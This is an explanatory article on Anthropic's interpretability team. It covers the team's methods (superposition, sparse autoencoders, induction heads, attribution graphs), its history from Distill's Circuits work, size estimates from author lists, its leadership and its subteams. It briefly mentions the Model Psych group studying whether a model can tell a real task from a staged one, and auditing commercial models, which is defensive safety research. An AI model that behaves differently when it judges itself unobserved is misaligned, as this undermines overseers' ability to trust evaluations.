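# Anthropic's interpretability team: how it grew, how it is organised and how it publishes

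## What does the team study, and where did it come from?

Anthropic is the American AI company that makes the Claude language models. Its interpretability team studies what happens inside such models between a question and its answer. Anthropic describes this work on its *Research* page as a foundation for AI safety. The hope is that engineers who can see how a model arrives at its outputs can look for dangerous behaviour directly, before it appears in use. The team's branch of the subject is called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its internal computations. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who led the team's first project, coined the term.

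Reverse engineering is necessary because nobody wrote a language model line by line. Engineers write code for its general structure and for a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. The engineers can print out every weight, but they have no guide to what each one does. When someone types a question, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the list through many layers that each alter it, and turns the result back into words. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, compares them to neural activity in a brain and says that people cannot easily decode them.

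In the team's first report, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wanted to reverse engineer a trained network, much as a programmer can sometimes recover readable source code from only a compiled binary. They wanted to do this because developers and users keep discovering abilities in large models years after training, some of them harmful.

### Features, superposition and circuits

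The natural way to start studying a neural network is with a single neuron, which computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it. If every neuron stood for one thing, researchers could label them all and read the network like a wiring diagram. Some neurons do stand for one thing. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one particular angle, and another that responds to dogs' heads whichever way the dog is facing.

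But they also found neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite the neuron as much as possible, they got whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so no subtle visual property links the three. They called such neurons polysemantic and regarded them as a serious obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that single connection stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine individually.

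Their favoured explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a recognisable concept or property of the input. A direction is a particular mix of neurons in set proportions.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how two neurons could carry three features. Suppose a cat's face drives neurons P and Q to 1 and 0, a car's front drives them to 1 and 1, and a cat's leg drives them to 1 and 2. Like 4e:55, neuron P alone doesn't distinguish the three features, because it is at 1 in every case, but the two neurons together do. If the responses simply add up, though, a picture with both a cat's face and a cat's leg gives 2 and 2, the same as a strong response to a car's front. Superposition therefore works well only if most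 features are absent most of the time.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the packing. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of few active features:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, with one number per neuron, and each f gives the strength of that feature on the current input. The list usually has many more directions than the model has neurons. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of many features at once. In the toy case, a successful autoencoder would learn the directions (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and would represent the activation (1, 2) as the third feature at strength 1, with the other features at zero. The team also calls this method dictionary learning.

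The autoencoder doesn't label its features. A person, or another model, has to work out that the third feature means "cat's leg" from the inputs that activate it most strongly, so every label is an interpretation and may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) mention this difficulty in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and add that the features an autoencoder finds can leave unpredictable gaps in what they cover.

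Superposition is still a hypothesis. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues that the field misread the early evidence for it and that several ordinary, mostly fixable problems caused the polysemanticity in early networks. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged this a solid contribution that some of its admirers had oversold, and warned that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% interpretable neurons was not a like-for-like comparison. If the estimate holds up, single neurons are a better unit of study than the team assumed when it turned to sparse autoencoders, though the features it found could still be real.

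Explaining a network requires knowing how its labelled parts work together, as well as what each one does. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced the curve detectors back to cruder curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The positive weights between an early curve detector and a later one lay along the shape of the curve. To check their understanding of the circuit, they used it to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

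For language models, the team's main tool of this kind has been the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as a model answered one prompt. The nodes are the active features, and each arrow carries an estimate of how far one feature pushed another up or down. Each prompt requires its own graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount the team's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", already represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit" at the end of that line, before it had produced any of the second. An attribution graph lets a researcher trace how "rabbit" influenced the words that lead up to it.

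### From Google Brain to Anthropic

Olah left the University of Toronto after a year of mathematics. He joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, as an intern in 2015 and later became a research scientist there. He contributed to DeepDream, a 2015 project that turned a vision network's internal responses into hallucinatory pictures. In 2017 he co-founded Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal for interactive machine-learning articles, which he edited with Shan Carter. In 2018 he left Google to lead the interpretability team at OpenAI.

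There he, Carter, Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov wrote *Zoom In*, the first essay in Circuits, a series that ran in Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. The plan, set out in the series introduction, was to go through InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons one by one and try to understand each neuron and its connections. Anyone interested could join the collaboration on the journal's Slack. Contributors would write short papers on single circuits or small families of features, and experts from adjacent fields would add critical commentary.

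Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple account of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues instead followed the example of early microscopists, and asked what would happen if people spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and weights. They proposed that features are the fundamental units of a network, that weights join them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative and knew that many other researchers doubted them. Some held that vision networks respond mostly to texture, and that neurons which seem to detect objects do not. So to support the claim that some neurons detect curves, Olah's group assembled seven lines of evidence, from synthetic test images to a handmade circuit.

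Olah left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic the following year. A new group formed around him there. None of his five co-authors on *Zoom In* is among the 25 authors of the December 2021 report, though two of them, Goh and Cammarata, appear in its acknowledgements.

That list of 25 is a poor guide to who did the interpretability research, because it includes company founders such as Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and many people who built the systems for training models. According to the report's statement of contributions, the ideas came from a year of conversations and experiments among four people: Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Olah. Elhage made the small models for the study and created the main software for looking inside models of any size. Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads (the units that move information from one token to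 another). Nanda improved the group's account of how those heads combine, and he and Olah analysed the small models. Olah also developed the foundational ideas, drafted the text and led the project. Elhage, Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Ben Mann are credited as core infrastructure contributors.

Anthropic stated the aim as a question on the front page of the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website the group set up while Distill was on hiatus: "Can we reverse engineer transformer language models into human-understandable computer programs?" The transformer is the design behind modern language models, and nobody had yet attempted a comparable project on one. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the historical agenda as a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how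 those components interact.

An ordinary transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token's information separately. Elhage and colleagues started about as small as they could, removing the MLP layers and studying models with at most two attention layers. GPT-3, then a leading model, has 96 layers. A model with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". A model with one attention layer can also use patterns with a gap in them, where an earlier token and the current one jointly change the odds of what comes next.

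In two-layer models, the team found a mechanism it named the induction head. A head in the first layer records, at each position, which token came just before. A head in the second layer looks for a position where the recorded token matches the current one, and raises the probability of the token at that position. If a story has already mentioned a "Mrs Quillfeather", then at the next "Mrs" the second head finds the earlier "Quillfeather", because the token recorded there is "Mrs". It then makes that name more likely, even if it never appeared in the training data. Neither head can do this alone, so someone who looked only at where the second head attends would miss the first head's role.

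The group acknowledged in the report that its method explained only a limited part of a real model. MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and understanding them seemed to require neurons with clear individual meanings. The group had had limited success in finding such neurons, and it suspected that superposition was the reason. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah described the framework as work from a time when the team could not extract features.

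Much of the later research addressed that gap. A March 2022 report still dealt with attention, and studied induction heads in much larger models. That September the team returned to toy models, which it built to observe how superposition arises. In October 2023 it used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and in May 2024 it did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku followed in March 2025. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues identified patterns for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they affect behaviour. Adding the "blissful" pattern to an activity raised the model's stated preference for it by 212 points on average, on a rating scale like that of chess, and adding "hostile" lowered it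 by 303. They do not claim that the model feels anything. In May Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions are readable but sometimes contain invented details. In July Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) described a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that can hold only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the activity inside the model. The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of conscious access. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently but lost nearly all its multi-step reasoning. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, does not claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture, and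 its basic method detects only concepts that fit into a single token.

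## How large is the team, and how do we know?

Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members in June 2024, the last date for which there is a firm figure. Anthropic has kept hiring since. The team probably had several dozen members by 2026, but that estimate is based on indirect evidence from job advertisements, author lists and the company's growth.

### The team's own figures

In April 2024, Olah, Carter and three colleagues put the team at 17 people in a Circuits Update, one of the short posts in which the team shares preliminary results. They guessed that the whole field of mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Because the team had such a large share of those jobs, they thought sharing its plans could help people considering a career in the field. The team had hired ten people in 2023, was still hiring, and expected to grow substantially through 2024 and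 into 2025.

The count had risen by one, to 18, when Anthropic published *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* on 13 June 2024. The post was meant to attract engineers. The team worked in San Francisco, Boston, New York, Seattle and London, and was looking for at least five senior engineers and two managers. If it had filled those seven jobs and lost nobody, it would have reached 25.

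| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | About 7 members | Inference from the figures below |
| During 2023 | 10 hires | Anthropic, April 2024 |
| April 2024 | 17 members | Anthropic, April 2024 |
| June 2024 | 18 members, at least 7 more sought | Anthropic, June 2024 |

The figure of seven members at the start of 2023 comes from subtracting the ten hires from the 17 members. The true number was lower if some of the 17 joined between January and April 2024, and higher if people left in the meantime. For example, two arrivals in early 2024 and no departures would mean the team began 2023 with five people, while two arrivals and three departures would mean it began with eight.

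Some people certainly stopped working with the team. The conversations and experiments of Olah, Elhage, Olsson and Nanda produced the 2021 framework, but only Olah has a byline in the April 2024 update. None of the other three is an author of the team's long methods report of March 2025 either. They may well have left before 2023, in which case the subtraction is still correct.

Transfers within Anthropic could instead lower the estimate for early 2023. Emmanuel Ameisen, the lead author of that 2025 report, said in Latent Space's podcast episode *The Utility of Interpretability* that he had fine-tuned Anthropic's commercial models (trained them further for use in products) before he moved to interpretability. If the ten hires leave out people who transferred as he did, the team of early 2023 was even smaller. It was small either way, and if everyone hired in 2023 stayed, ten of the 17 members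 in April 2024 had been there for less than 16 months.

Even the figures of 17 and 18 are slightly inexact, because some people belong to more than one team. In its April update, Anthropic announced a working group on model designs that would be easier to interpret. Its members would belong to both Interpretability and Pretraining, the team responsible for the first and largest stage of a model's training, and would sometimes work on either team's projects. Two months later, Anthropic described the borders between its teams as "porous". Olah and his colleagues did not explain whether their 17 included people who belonged to more than one team.

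### After June 2024

The job advertisements show continued hiring but don't give the team's total size. By October 2024 the team was no longer actively looking for managers, though Anthropic still invited candidates to apply so that it could consider them when the search resumed. Four months earlier it had wanted two managers, so it had either filled the posts or put them off.

An advertisement from early 2026, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, again listed no open manager posts. But the company said it was "actively growing" its group of research engineers and research scientists, and it wanted future managers for what it called a fast-growing team. Employers have an incentive to describe their teams this way to applicants, but Anthropic would be unlikely to advertise for engineers and scientists for so long if the team weren't growing.

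The team's official page doesn't show its size either. In late 2026 Anthropic listed 35 articles there under Interpretability, compared with 50 for Alignment and 38 for the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models. The number of posts is a poor measure of team size, because a post can be a short write-up or the result of a year's work by a large team.

One wiki also lists an estimate of about 50 members. It cites no published source, so the figure deserves little weight, though it could be right. Olah and his colleagues gave the same number in 2024 for the entire field, and somebody may have confused the two.

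### Counting authors

Another way to estimate the team's size is to count the authors listed on each report. This method fails badly for the 2021 framework, which has 25 authors but grew out of the work of four people.

The April 2024 update allows a better test, because the team published its headcount in the same place. The team had 17 members, and thirteen different people have bylines on the update's nine posts. The bylines therefore missed at least four people, even though the posts covered topics from training methods to the history of theories of heat. A single post would have been a much worse guide, because none has more than five authors and three have only one.

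*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which set out the method behind attribution graphs, has the most informative author list. It has 27 names, eight of them marked as core contributors. Twelve of the 13 people with bylines in April 2024 are among the 27, which suggests that the list is close to a roster of the team. The total is also close to 25, the size the team would have reached by filling its seven vacancies. Neither number is a headcount, but together they make a size in the mid-twenties plausible for early 2025.

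The author list is an imperfect measure of the team's size. Its key has a symbol for work "performed while at Anthropic", which usually marks a contributor who has since left. People from other teams can also be listed for helping with one part of a project. The match with 25 could be a coincidence, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the seven posts it filled or how many members left.

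The author lists from 2026 are shorter. The team's report on emotion concepts has 16 names, according to the author line reproduced in Discourse Depot's *Metaphor Audit* (2026), an analysis of the report's wording. The paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues lists 20.

| Report | Date | Authors | How the list relates to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | December 2021 | 25 | Four people supplied the ideas |
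| *Circuits Updates* (nine posts) | April 2024 | 13 | The team had 17 members |
| *Circuit Tracing* | March 2025 | 27 | Includes 12 of the 13 from April 2024 |
| *Emotion Concepts* | April 2026 | 16 | 9 are also on *Circuit Tracing* |
| *Natural Language Autoencoders* | May 2026 | 20 | 5 are also on *Circuit Tracing* |

The team probably did not shrink, although the number of people listed on a report fell from 27 to 20 in 14 months. The two 2026 reports, which came out about a month apart, together list 31 different people, and only five are on both. Separate groups seem to have been working on separate projects, whereas most of the team had put its name to *Circuit Tracing*.

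Adding the 2025 list brings the total to 48 people. That is close to the unsourced figure of 50, but it is a poor check on it. The 48 include everyone who contributed over more than a year, whichever team they belonged to and whether or not they stayed. *Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors, 17 of whom are on neither of the two later reports, and the lists don't show which of them had left and which were busy with something else. The count also misses any member who worked only on other projects. The first problem makes the count too high and the second makes it too low, and the lists don't show which effect is larger.

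### Is it one of the largest teams of its kind?

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team was almost certainly one of the largest in the field. By its own estimate, it had 17 of the field's 50 positions, or about a third. The other 33 were too few for two more teams of 17, so at most one other group could have been as large.

The estimate of 50 was rough, and Olah and his colleagues did not explain how they reached it. The team held 43% of the positions if the field had 40, and 28% if it had 60. A field of 60 would also have had room for two other teams of the same size. But the general conclusion holds even if the estimate was quite far off. For four other groups to have matched the team, the field would have needed at least 85 full-time positions, 70% more than the estimate.

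A third of the positions does not necessarily mean a third of the research, because a count of full-time positions may leave out students and people with other jobs who do this kind of work. Ameisen said on the Latent Space podcast that people can contribute to interpretability without much computing power, because they can study freely available models, sometimes on a laptop. He mentioned MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety research, as a regular source of such papers. The April 2024 update recommended work by six outside researchers who had traced circuits of features in Pythia, a small open model with 70 million parameters.

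The one-third share is a 2024 figure and should not be applied to later years, because the field has grown since. Ameisen, speaking in 2025, described an explosion of research from many different labs. If the number of positions elsewhere grew faster than the team, the team's share fell even as it hired. The April estimate also cannot be used to rank Anthropic's team against those at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Goodfire, which all do interpretability research, because it did not divide the other 33 positions among employers.

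### Growth beside the rest of Anthropic

Anthropic's total workforce grew more than fivefold in 21 months, from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its IPO registration statement, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, which relies on CNN's reporting, gives matching figures of fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024 and around 5,300 in September 2026.

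The team's published figures stop six months before the company's begin, so the two growth rates cover different periods. If the team had seven people at the start of 2023, it grew to roughly two and a half times that size by April 2024. That is also fast, but adding ten people to a group of seven is a very different task from adding more than 4,000 to a company of 940.

By a rough calculation, if the team still had only 18 members at the end of 2024, it made up about 1.9% of the company and would have needed about 100 members by September 2026 to keep that share. If it had already grown to 25, it would have needed about 140. A team of 50, the unsourced figure, would make up a little under 1% of the company in September 2026.

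The two reports from spring 2026 have only 31 authors between them, some of whom may work elsewhere in the company. Nothing published rules out a team of 100, but a team that large would probably have produced reports with more authors. It is more likely that the team has grown while becoming a smaller part of Anthropic. That need not mean the company cares less about interpretability, since a business growing this quickly also has to hire people for sales, customer support and office operations.

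## Who leads the team, and how is it divided?

Chris Olah was the interpretability team's research lead in April 2026, according to Anthropic's job advertisements at the time. Jack Lindsey leads a subteam called Model Psych, and in December 2026 he wrote the post that set out the whole team's priorities. Anthropic doesn't name any leaders on the team's web page, so outsiders have to infer the other roles from bylines, advertisements and interviews.

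### Leaders and departures

Anthropic called Olah "our research lead" in at least three job advertisements between November 2025 and April 2026, including *Research Scientist, Interpretability* in March. The wording may have been out of date. In the April advertisement, Anthropic still described the attribution-graph reports of March 2025 as the team's most recent work, so nobody had properly revised the text for about a year. Olah was still contributing to research that spring, though, since he co-wrote the report on emotion concepts with 15 others.

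He also spoke at the Vatican in May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical on AI, and argued that technology companies can't be left to govern AI alone, according to Economyup's Italian profile *Chi è Chris Olah, cofondatore di Anthropic con gli Amodei*. The Catholic Herald has since mentioned his meetings with religious leaders about how to make Claude morally good and whether AI models might be conscious. It is unclear how much day-to-day direction he still gives the researchers.

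Lindsey joined Anthropic in about spring 2024. Two years later, in a podcast interview with his father, *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, Lindsey (2026) said he didn't really know his official job title. His profile page at the training programme MATS, *Jack Lindsey*, lists him as a "Member of Technical Staff". That title doesn't indicate his seniority, but on the same page he describes himself as the leader of Model Psych. His December post shows that he can speak for the whole team, but not that he runs it.

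The best clue to the team's other leaders is the hiring plan it published in April 2024. Olah, Shan Carter, Adam Jermyn, Josh Batson and Tom Henighan signed it, and people who announce a team's hiring plans usually have some responsibility for them. Henighan probably led the work on training sparse autoencoders, because he is the last-named author of both posts about it in the same update, and research groups often list the senior person last. Jermyn and Olah announced the working group on model designs. Carter signed none of the update's other eight posts, which would fit a manager's job, but that is a guess.

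Batson was the contact for readers of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025), which applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. All five signatories of the hiring plan are among its 27 authors. A year later, Batson is the only one of the five on both the emotion report and the May 2026 paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Olah and Henighan are on the emotion report only, and Carter and Jermyn are on neither. They may have left, moved to another team or worked on something else.

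Some former members now work for Google DeepMind, a competitor. Neel Nanda, one of the four people behind the 2021 framework, is the first-named author of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Callum McDougall is another of its eight authors. He was on Anthropic's author list nine months earlier, so he seems to have either changed companies in 2025 or contributed to Anthropic's project only temporarily. It is unclear whether Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson, who worked with Nanda on the framework, left Anthropic or only the team.

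| Person | Best evidence of a role | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Research lead in advertisements up to April 2026 | Co-founder; research lead unconfirmed after April 2026 |
| Jack Lindsey | Leader of Model Psych, spring 2026 | Wrote the team's priorities post, December 2026 |
| Josh Batson | Contact author, March 2025 | Author, May 2026; title unknown |
| Tom Henighan | Probably led dictionary learning in 2024 | Author, April 2026; title unknown |
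| Shan Carter | Possibly a manager in 2024 | Unconfirmed after March 2025 |
| Adam Jermyn | Co-announced the architectures group, 2024 | Unconfirmed after March 2025 |
| Neel Nanda | One of four originators of the 2021 framework | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
| Callum McDougall | Author, March 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |

### The subteams of 2024

In April 2024 the team had 17 people in three subteams: dictionary learning, attention and circuits. The dictionary learning subteam worked on sparse autoencoders. The other two presumably worked on attention heads and the connections between features, respectively.

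These subjects depend on one another. A circuit made of features is only as good as the features, so the circuits researchers needed what the dictionary-learning researchers produced. Tracing how "rabbit" at the end of one line shapes the next also requires explaining the attention heads, which carry the information from one line to the next.

The working group on model designs, which Olah and Jermyn announced that month, was to be smaller than these three. As an example of a design that makes the team's work harder, they gave layer normalisation, a step inside a transformer that rescales a list of activations to a standard size. A simplified version divides each activation by the list's length as a vector, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). If another part of the model changes the 4 to 0, the result becomes (1, 0). The first number rises from 0.6 to 1 even though the original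 3 hasn't changed. To explain that rise, a researcher has to account for every other entry in the list, and real lists have thousands of entries.

The team had spent years trying to remove this step. It had also tried SoLU, a change to how a model's neurons respond to their inputs, which was meant to give more neurons a clear meaning. By 2024, Olah and Jermyn had concluded that SoLU was the wrong approach to that problem, but they still thought that work on model design might save a great deal of interpretability work later.

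The group needed to work with Pretraining because changing the architecture generally means training a new model, which the interpretability researchers couldn't do alone at the scale of Claude. Pretraining also has its own priorities, and a design that is easier to read but makes the model slower or less capable would be hard to justify to them. The collaboration seems to have lasted, since an Anthropic advertisement still listed an "Interpretability Architectures project" with Pretraining in March 2026, though some of its text was old. Anthropic didn't mention any commercial model that uses a design from the project.

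### Why a subteam has two leaders

Anthropic prefers to split the leadership of its larger subteams between two people. A Technical Research Lead sets the scientific direction, and a Team Manager handles people, projects and hiring. Anthropic gave its reasons in an April 2024 job advertisement, *Team Manager, Interpretability*. Each subteam needs both research and engineering, and as it grows it also needs project and people management. Anthropic thought one person could not sustainably lead all four for a larger team.

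If a subteam wanted to train a much larger sparse autoencoder, the research lead would judge whether the result was likely to be worth the computing time and what would count as success. The manager would work out who was free to do it, which other teams had to help, and whether the subteam needed to hire someone. The manager would also handle conversations that an excellent scientist may lack both the time and the talent for, such as one with an engineer who has spent six months on infrastructure and wants to do more research.

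The split also lets the research lead be an "individual contributor", someone whose main job is technical work rather than managing staff. In many organisations, a scientist who wants more influence has to become a manager and give up most of the science.

Anthropic made the research lead mainly responsible for direction but asked the manager to help set priorities, so their roles overlap. They could disagree if, for example, the research lead wants to continue a failing project and the manager wants to move its people elsewhere. Anthropic treated this division of roles as a default and said that other ways of dividing the work had succeeded.

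By November 2025 the job had become more technical. Anthropic was advertising for a "Research Manager" with a background in machine learning or a related field and a record of leading highly technical teams. In 2024 a year of technical experience had been a bonus. The manager would still be paired with a research lead, and the two would now "partner" on direction, whereas the earlier advertisement had played down the manager's role in setting it. The manager also had to maintain a deep understanding of the research and its implications for safety.

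Anthropic didn't explain the change, but a manager who can't follow the research would struggle to tell whether an experiment is late because it is hard or because someone is doing it badly. By April 2026 the company was taking only expressions of interest, and it has not named its current managers.

### Model Psych, other teams and the Fellows

Model Psych is the clearest addition to the structure since 2024. Hayden Field reported in The Verge article *Anthropic studied what gives an AI system its 'personality'* that Lindsey was leading a "fledgling" team for "AI psychiatry" and that the company was hiring for it. By April 2026 the team was called Model Psych.

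He confirmed that his group is part of the interpretability team. He compared interpretability to neuroscience, and his group's work to research on the border between cognitive neuroscience and psychology. The group studies models' personality traits, emotional reactions, introspection (whether a model can report on its own internal states) and situational awareness, such as whether a model can tell a real task from a staged one. It also uses its methods to audit Anthropic's commercial models.

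The three subteams of 2024 each focused on a method or a part of the model. Model Psych instead starts from a model's behaviour, such as acting as if it were afraid, and looks inside the model for the cause. It is unclear whether the older subteams still exist, but in June 2026 Anthropic still described sparse autoencoders, one of their methods, as a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour.

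The team also works closely with other parts of Anthropic. In 2024 it singled out the Alignment team as a partner, and by 2026 it named Alignment Science and Societal Impacts, which studies how AI affects people. For example, the May 2026 paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has Batson and Lindsey as co-authors, along with Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who are both known for alignment research. Two years earlier, Marks was an outsider and the first author of the Pythia study that the team recommended in April 2024.

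Some of the team's posts now come from the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which people from outside the permanent staff do research projects with the company. The Circuits Updates of June and October 2026 each contain one post, and both posts describe Fellows projects.

In the June post, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried to make sparse autoencoders easier to use. An ordinary autoencoder gives a separate list of active features for every token, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of results. The researchers instead averaged the activations over each turn (one message from the user or the model) and trained an autoencoder on the averages.

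Researchers tested the averaged autoencoder on a wrong answer to a simple puzzle, where the model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features related to numbers and arithmetic. The averaged one's strongest feature related to incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is far more useful to someone looking for mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, chose the averaged features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But the averaged features lost detail. Using them, the judge picked the right turn out of ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for the ordinary features.

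Kola Ayonrinde led the October project, with Lindsey as co-author. It improved the Jacobian lens, the method from the global workspace paper for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The original lens averages measurements from many positions in a text with equal weight, though some are very noisy. According to Anthropic, the new version sorts the activations into clusters, measures each cluster separately and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, this mostly means discarding the bad clusters.

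Experienced staff worked on both projects. Nick Turner, a core contributor to the March 2025 reports, edited the first, and Lindsey co-wrote the second. Fellows add to the team's output without necessarily joining it permanently, which is another reason to be careful when estimating the team's size from author counts.

### Places and professions

The team's largest group has long been in San Francisco. In June 2024 Anthropic said that members there came into the office several days a week and others worked from four other cities. Anthropic was open to remote workers who could spend about a quarter of the year at one of its offices.

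Recruitment has since narrowed towards San Francisco. Candidates for the 2024 manager post could apply from Boston, New York, Seattle or London, though Anthropic strongly preferred San Francisco. The 2025 manager had to be in the San Francisco office three days a week. Anthropic also based the March 2026 research scientist post there and would consider remote work only for exceptional candidates. These terms applied to new hires, so existing members in other cities may well have stayed there.

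In 2024 the company listed the members' professional backgrounds as neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics, data visualisation and software engineering. It still accepts research scientists with a strong record in any field if they have done some interpretability work. Olah, who has no degree, once held a Thiel Fellowship, a grant from the investor Peter Thiel for young people who pursue projects outside universities. Emmanuel Ameisen came from applied machine learning and had written a book about building AI products, as he discussed on the Latent Space podcast.

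Lindsey has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Columbia University, where he studied how changes in the connections between brain cells produce learning. When asked how that qualified him to study language models, he said he wasn't sure it did. He explained that he switched because neuroscientists can record only some of an animal's neurons for a limited time, and have to get the animal to perform the task. With a language model, he can record every neuron and repeat the task as often as he likes. He added that researchers still don't really understand what goes on inside the models, so limited access to data was only part of the difficulty.

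### Does interpretability need "big science"?

Anthropic tells applicants that the highest-impact AI research will be "big science", and that it works as one cohesive team on a few large efforts rather than on "smaller and more specific puzzles". This describes the whole company and helps to recruit people to a large organisation. But it is also a real claim about how research should work, and interpretability is a good test of it because many small groups do it too.

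The attribution graphs best support the company's view. Tracing how a commercial model plans a rhyme required methods for extracting and connecting features, software to display the result, and access to the model. The work has twenty-seven authors. A university group of three could have had the same idea but would have struggled to carry it out on Claude. Ameisen argued on the podcast that the idea is often not the hardest part of research in his field, and that most of the value comes from running an experiment successfully and interpreting it correctly.

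But many of the ideas came from very small groups. Four people at Anthropic came up with the ideas behind the 2021 framework. Marks and five colleagues traced circuits of features in Pythia about a year before Anthropic published its attribution graphs. Access to Claude isn't always necessary either, since the Fellows who averaged activations over whole turns used the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

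A large team with a shared agenda can be wrong together, and the superposition hypothesis may turn out to be such a mistake. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata supported his case against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* with new results from InceptionV1. Ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with no change in its size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Almost none were when he and his colleagues first studied that layer. If he is also right about language models, Anthropic's team, one of the largest in the field, spent years on a harder approach than it needed.

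The work would still have some value in that case. In April 2024, Henighan compared superposition to caloric, the invisible fluid that scientists once thought carried heat. Caloric doesn't exist, but Sadi Carnot reasoned from it to an analysis of engines that still underlies the theory of heat. Henighan thought later evidence might well disprove superposition, but that the hypothesis could lead to useful safety methods anyway. I think this is a fair defence of using a doubtful theory, but a weaker defence of having most of a large team use the same one at once.

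Cammarata's essay is also an imperfect example of small science. It has one author, but he works at an interpretability company, refers to audits that "we" carried out, and discusses models with up to trillions of parameters. He wants to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale", meaning that AI agents would run large numbers of them. This might take few people but a lot of computing power.

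It makes most sense for large teams to do the work that only they can do. Google DeepMind's team adopted a version of this rule in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, resolving to choose problems by its comparative advantage. Anthropic's advantage is clearest in work on its unreleased models, which outsiders can't inspect. But two or three people with an open model can develop a new way to train an autoencoder or read a middle layer, and Anthropic can adopt it if it works. Anthropic already does some of this work through its Fellows, despite the remarks about smaller puzzles in its advertisements.

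## Why did the team need so many engineers?

Anthropic's interpretability team needed engineers because its main method, the sparse autoencoder, takes far more data and computing power on a commercial model than on a toy one. In a June 2024 appeal for engineers, Anthropic predicted that engineering would be one of the major bottlenecks to progress in interpretability, and ultimately in AI safety. It expected this to surprise people who knew only the team's early reports on small models, which had required relatively little engineering.

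### The first tools

Even the early work needed some special software. Researchers usually study a small model in a notebook, a document where they can run a few lines of code and see the result immediately. They load the model onto one GPU, the type of chip that runs most neural networks, and read its activations. But a large model may not fit on one GPU, or even on one computer with several. In *Garcon*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the tool they built for this problem.

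Garcon starts a server that spreads the model over as many GPUs as it needs. A researcher connects to the server from an ordinary notebook and attaches a "probe", a short piece of code, to a named point inside the model. The probe can copy the activations at that point or change them, for example by setting one neuron to zero to see how the output changes.

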